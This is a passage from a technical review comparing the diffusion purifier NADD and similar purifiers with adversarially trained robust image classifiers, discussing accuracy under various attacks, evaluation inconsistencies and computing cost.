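A purifier has to compete with these classifiers. NADD, by Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, is one of the strongest recent attempts with a standard classifier. Its correction repeatedly mixes the input back in so that the object survives the extra noise. With the published update rearranged, each denoising step is:

next x = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (input + u)

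The weight w falls as the noise decreases and becomes zero below a chosen noise level. The vector u has a random direction and a random length within set limits. It is meant to keep the result in a ring around the input, close enough to preserve the object but not so close that the attack returns.

NADD has the same problem as GDMP's pixel guidance, because the input may be an attacked image. The vector u offers little protection, since its best maximum length on CIFAR-10 was between 0.4 and 1.0, while an attack at 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. The accompanying theorem adds little, because with NADD's 38 noise levels it guarantees a minimum distance from the input in only about one run in 190.

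The uncorrected steps at the end matter much more. When Nguyen and colleagues kept correcting until the end, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attack. Stopping the corrections earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy.

NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, much less than earlier diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure (4.13 seconds) and Lee and Kim's (46.98 seconds). It still runs 29 denoising steps before classification, whereas a robust classifier needs one pass through one network.

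### Purifiers and robust classifiers compared

The purifiers use a standard WideResNet-70-16, and the table gives the lower of their PGD+EOT and AutoAttack results. For the robust classifiers, it gives the AutoAttack result. These classifiers were trained only on l-infinity attacks, so the last column tests them on a type of attack not used in their training.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
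|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.43% | 51.13% | 82.97% |
| NADD | 90.68% | 60.01% | 82.15% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2, Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Against l-infinity attacks, NADD is nearly 11 points behind a robust classifier of the same architecture from 2023. The difference in attacks is unlikely to explain this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust classifiers usually score about a point higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so evaluating both with PGD would widen it. NADD has also not yet been tested against DiffHammer, which took about ten points off DiffPure's score under PGD+EOT.

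Under AutoAttack alone, NADD scores 70.98%, level with the 2023 classifier. Nguyen and colleagues use AutoAttack results to say that NADD beats adversarial training, but they compare it only with classifiers from 2021 and 2022. NADD's accuracy is also 11 points lower under their own PGD+EOT test than under AutoAttack.

Purifiers have also lost their advantage in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, where newer robust classifiers lead by several points. Some of that lead comes from using transformers, and a purifier with a better standard classifier might narrow it.

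NADD has 76.23% standard accuracy on ImageNet, and Nguyen and colleagues call its 44.23% robust accuracy at 4/255 a record for both purification and adversarial training. The robust classifiers in their table reach at most 39.11%. ConvNeXt-B with diffusion features and generated images has almost the same standard accuracy as NADD and 56.42% robust accuracy. It has an advantage because it starts from DINOv3, but a transformer that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch still reached 50.24%.

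NADD's two-point lead over earlier purifiers is also doubtful. The table lists all its results as AutoAttack results, but the figures for DiffPure and for Lee and Kim's purifier match those Lee and Kim measured with PGD+EOT. The lead may therefore come from comparing results under different attacks.

### Where purification keeps an advantage

The best argument for a purifier is that it protects against unseen attacks, but how well it does so depends on the attack and the budget. At an l2 budget of 0.5, NADD is more than eight points ahead of the best l-infinity-trained classifier in the table. DiffPure's lead over that classifier looks similar under PGD+EOT, but DiffHammer reduced DiffPure to 74.49%, which leaves a lead of less than a point.

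The gap is much wider at an l2 budget of 1, where DiffPure led the robust classifier by about 32 points in the ADBM tests. That classifier is almost certainly the WideResNet-70-16 from Wang and colleagues, which keeps 69.78% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial training can cover l2 attacks if the developer expects them. Wu and colleagues' l2-trained transformer keeps 86.06% at the same budget, but it is a separate network, and a defender may not know which attack to expect.

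NADD is less general than it appears because Nguyen and colleagues chose different settings for the two attack types. On CIFAR-10, they stop the correction at a noise level of 0.585 for l-infinity attacks and 0.434 for l2 attacks, but a real system would have to choose one setting before seeing the attack. No purifier handles every attack either. For example, smooth changes reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%.

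The other advantage of purification is that the classifier needs no retraining. This matters when its weights are fixed, when several classifiers need protection, or when adversarial training would take too much computing. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 passes of adversarial training, at about two minutes each, take nearly three days on four H100 cards. A purifier can use an existing diffusion model immediately if that model was trained on similar images, but it must run the model on every image the system classifies. Purification may therefore take less computing overall if the classifier handles few images. Wang and colleagues considered it a poor choice for most deployments because it requires at least tens of times as much computing at test time.
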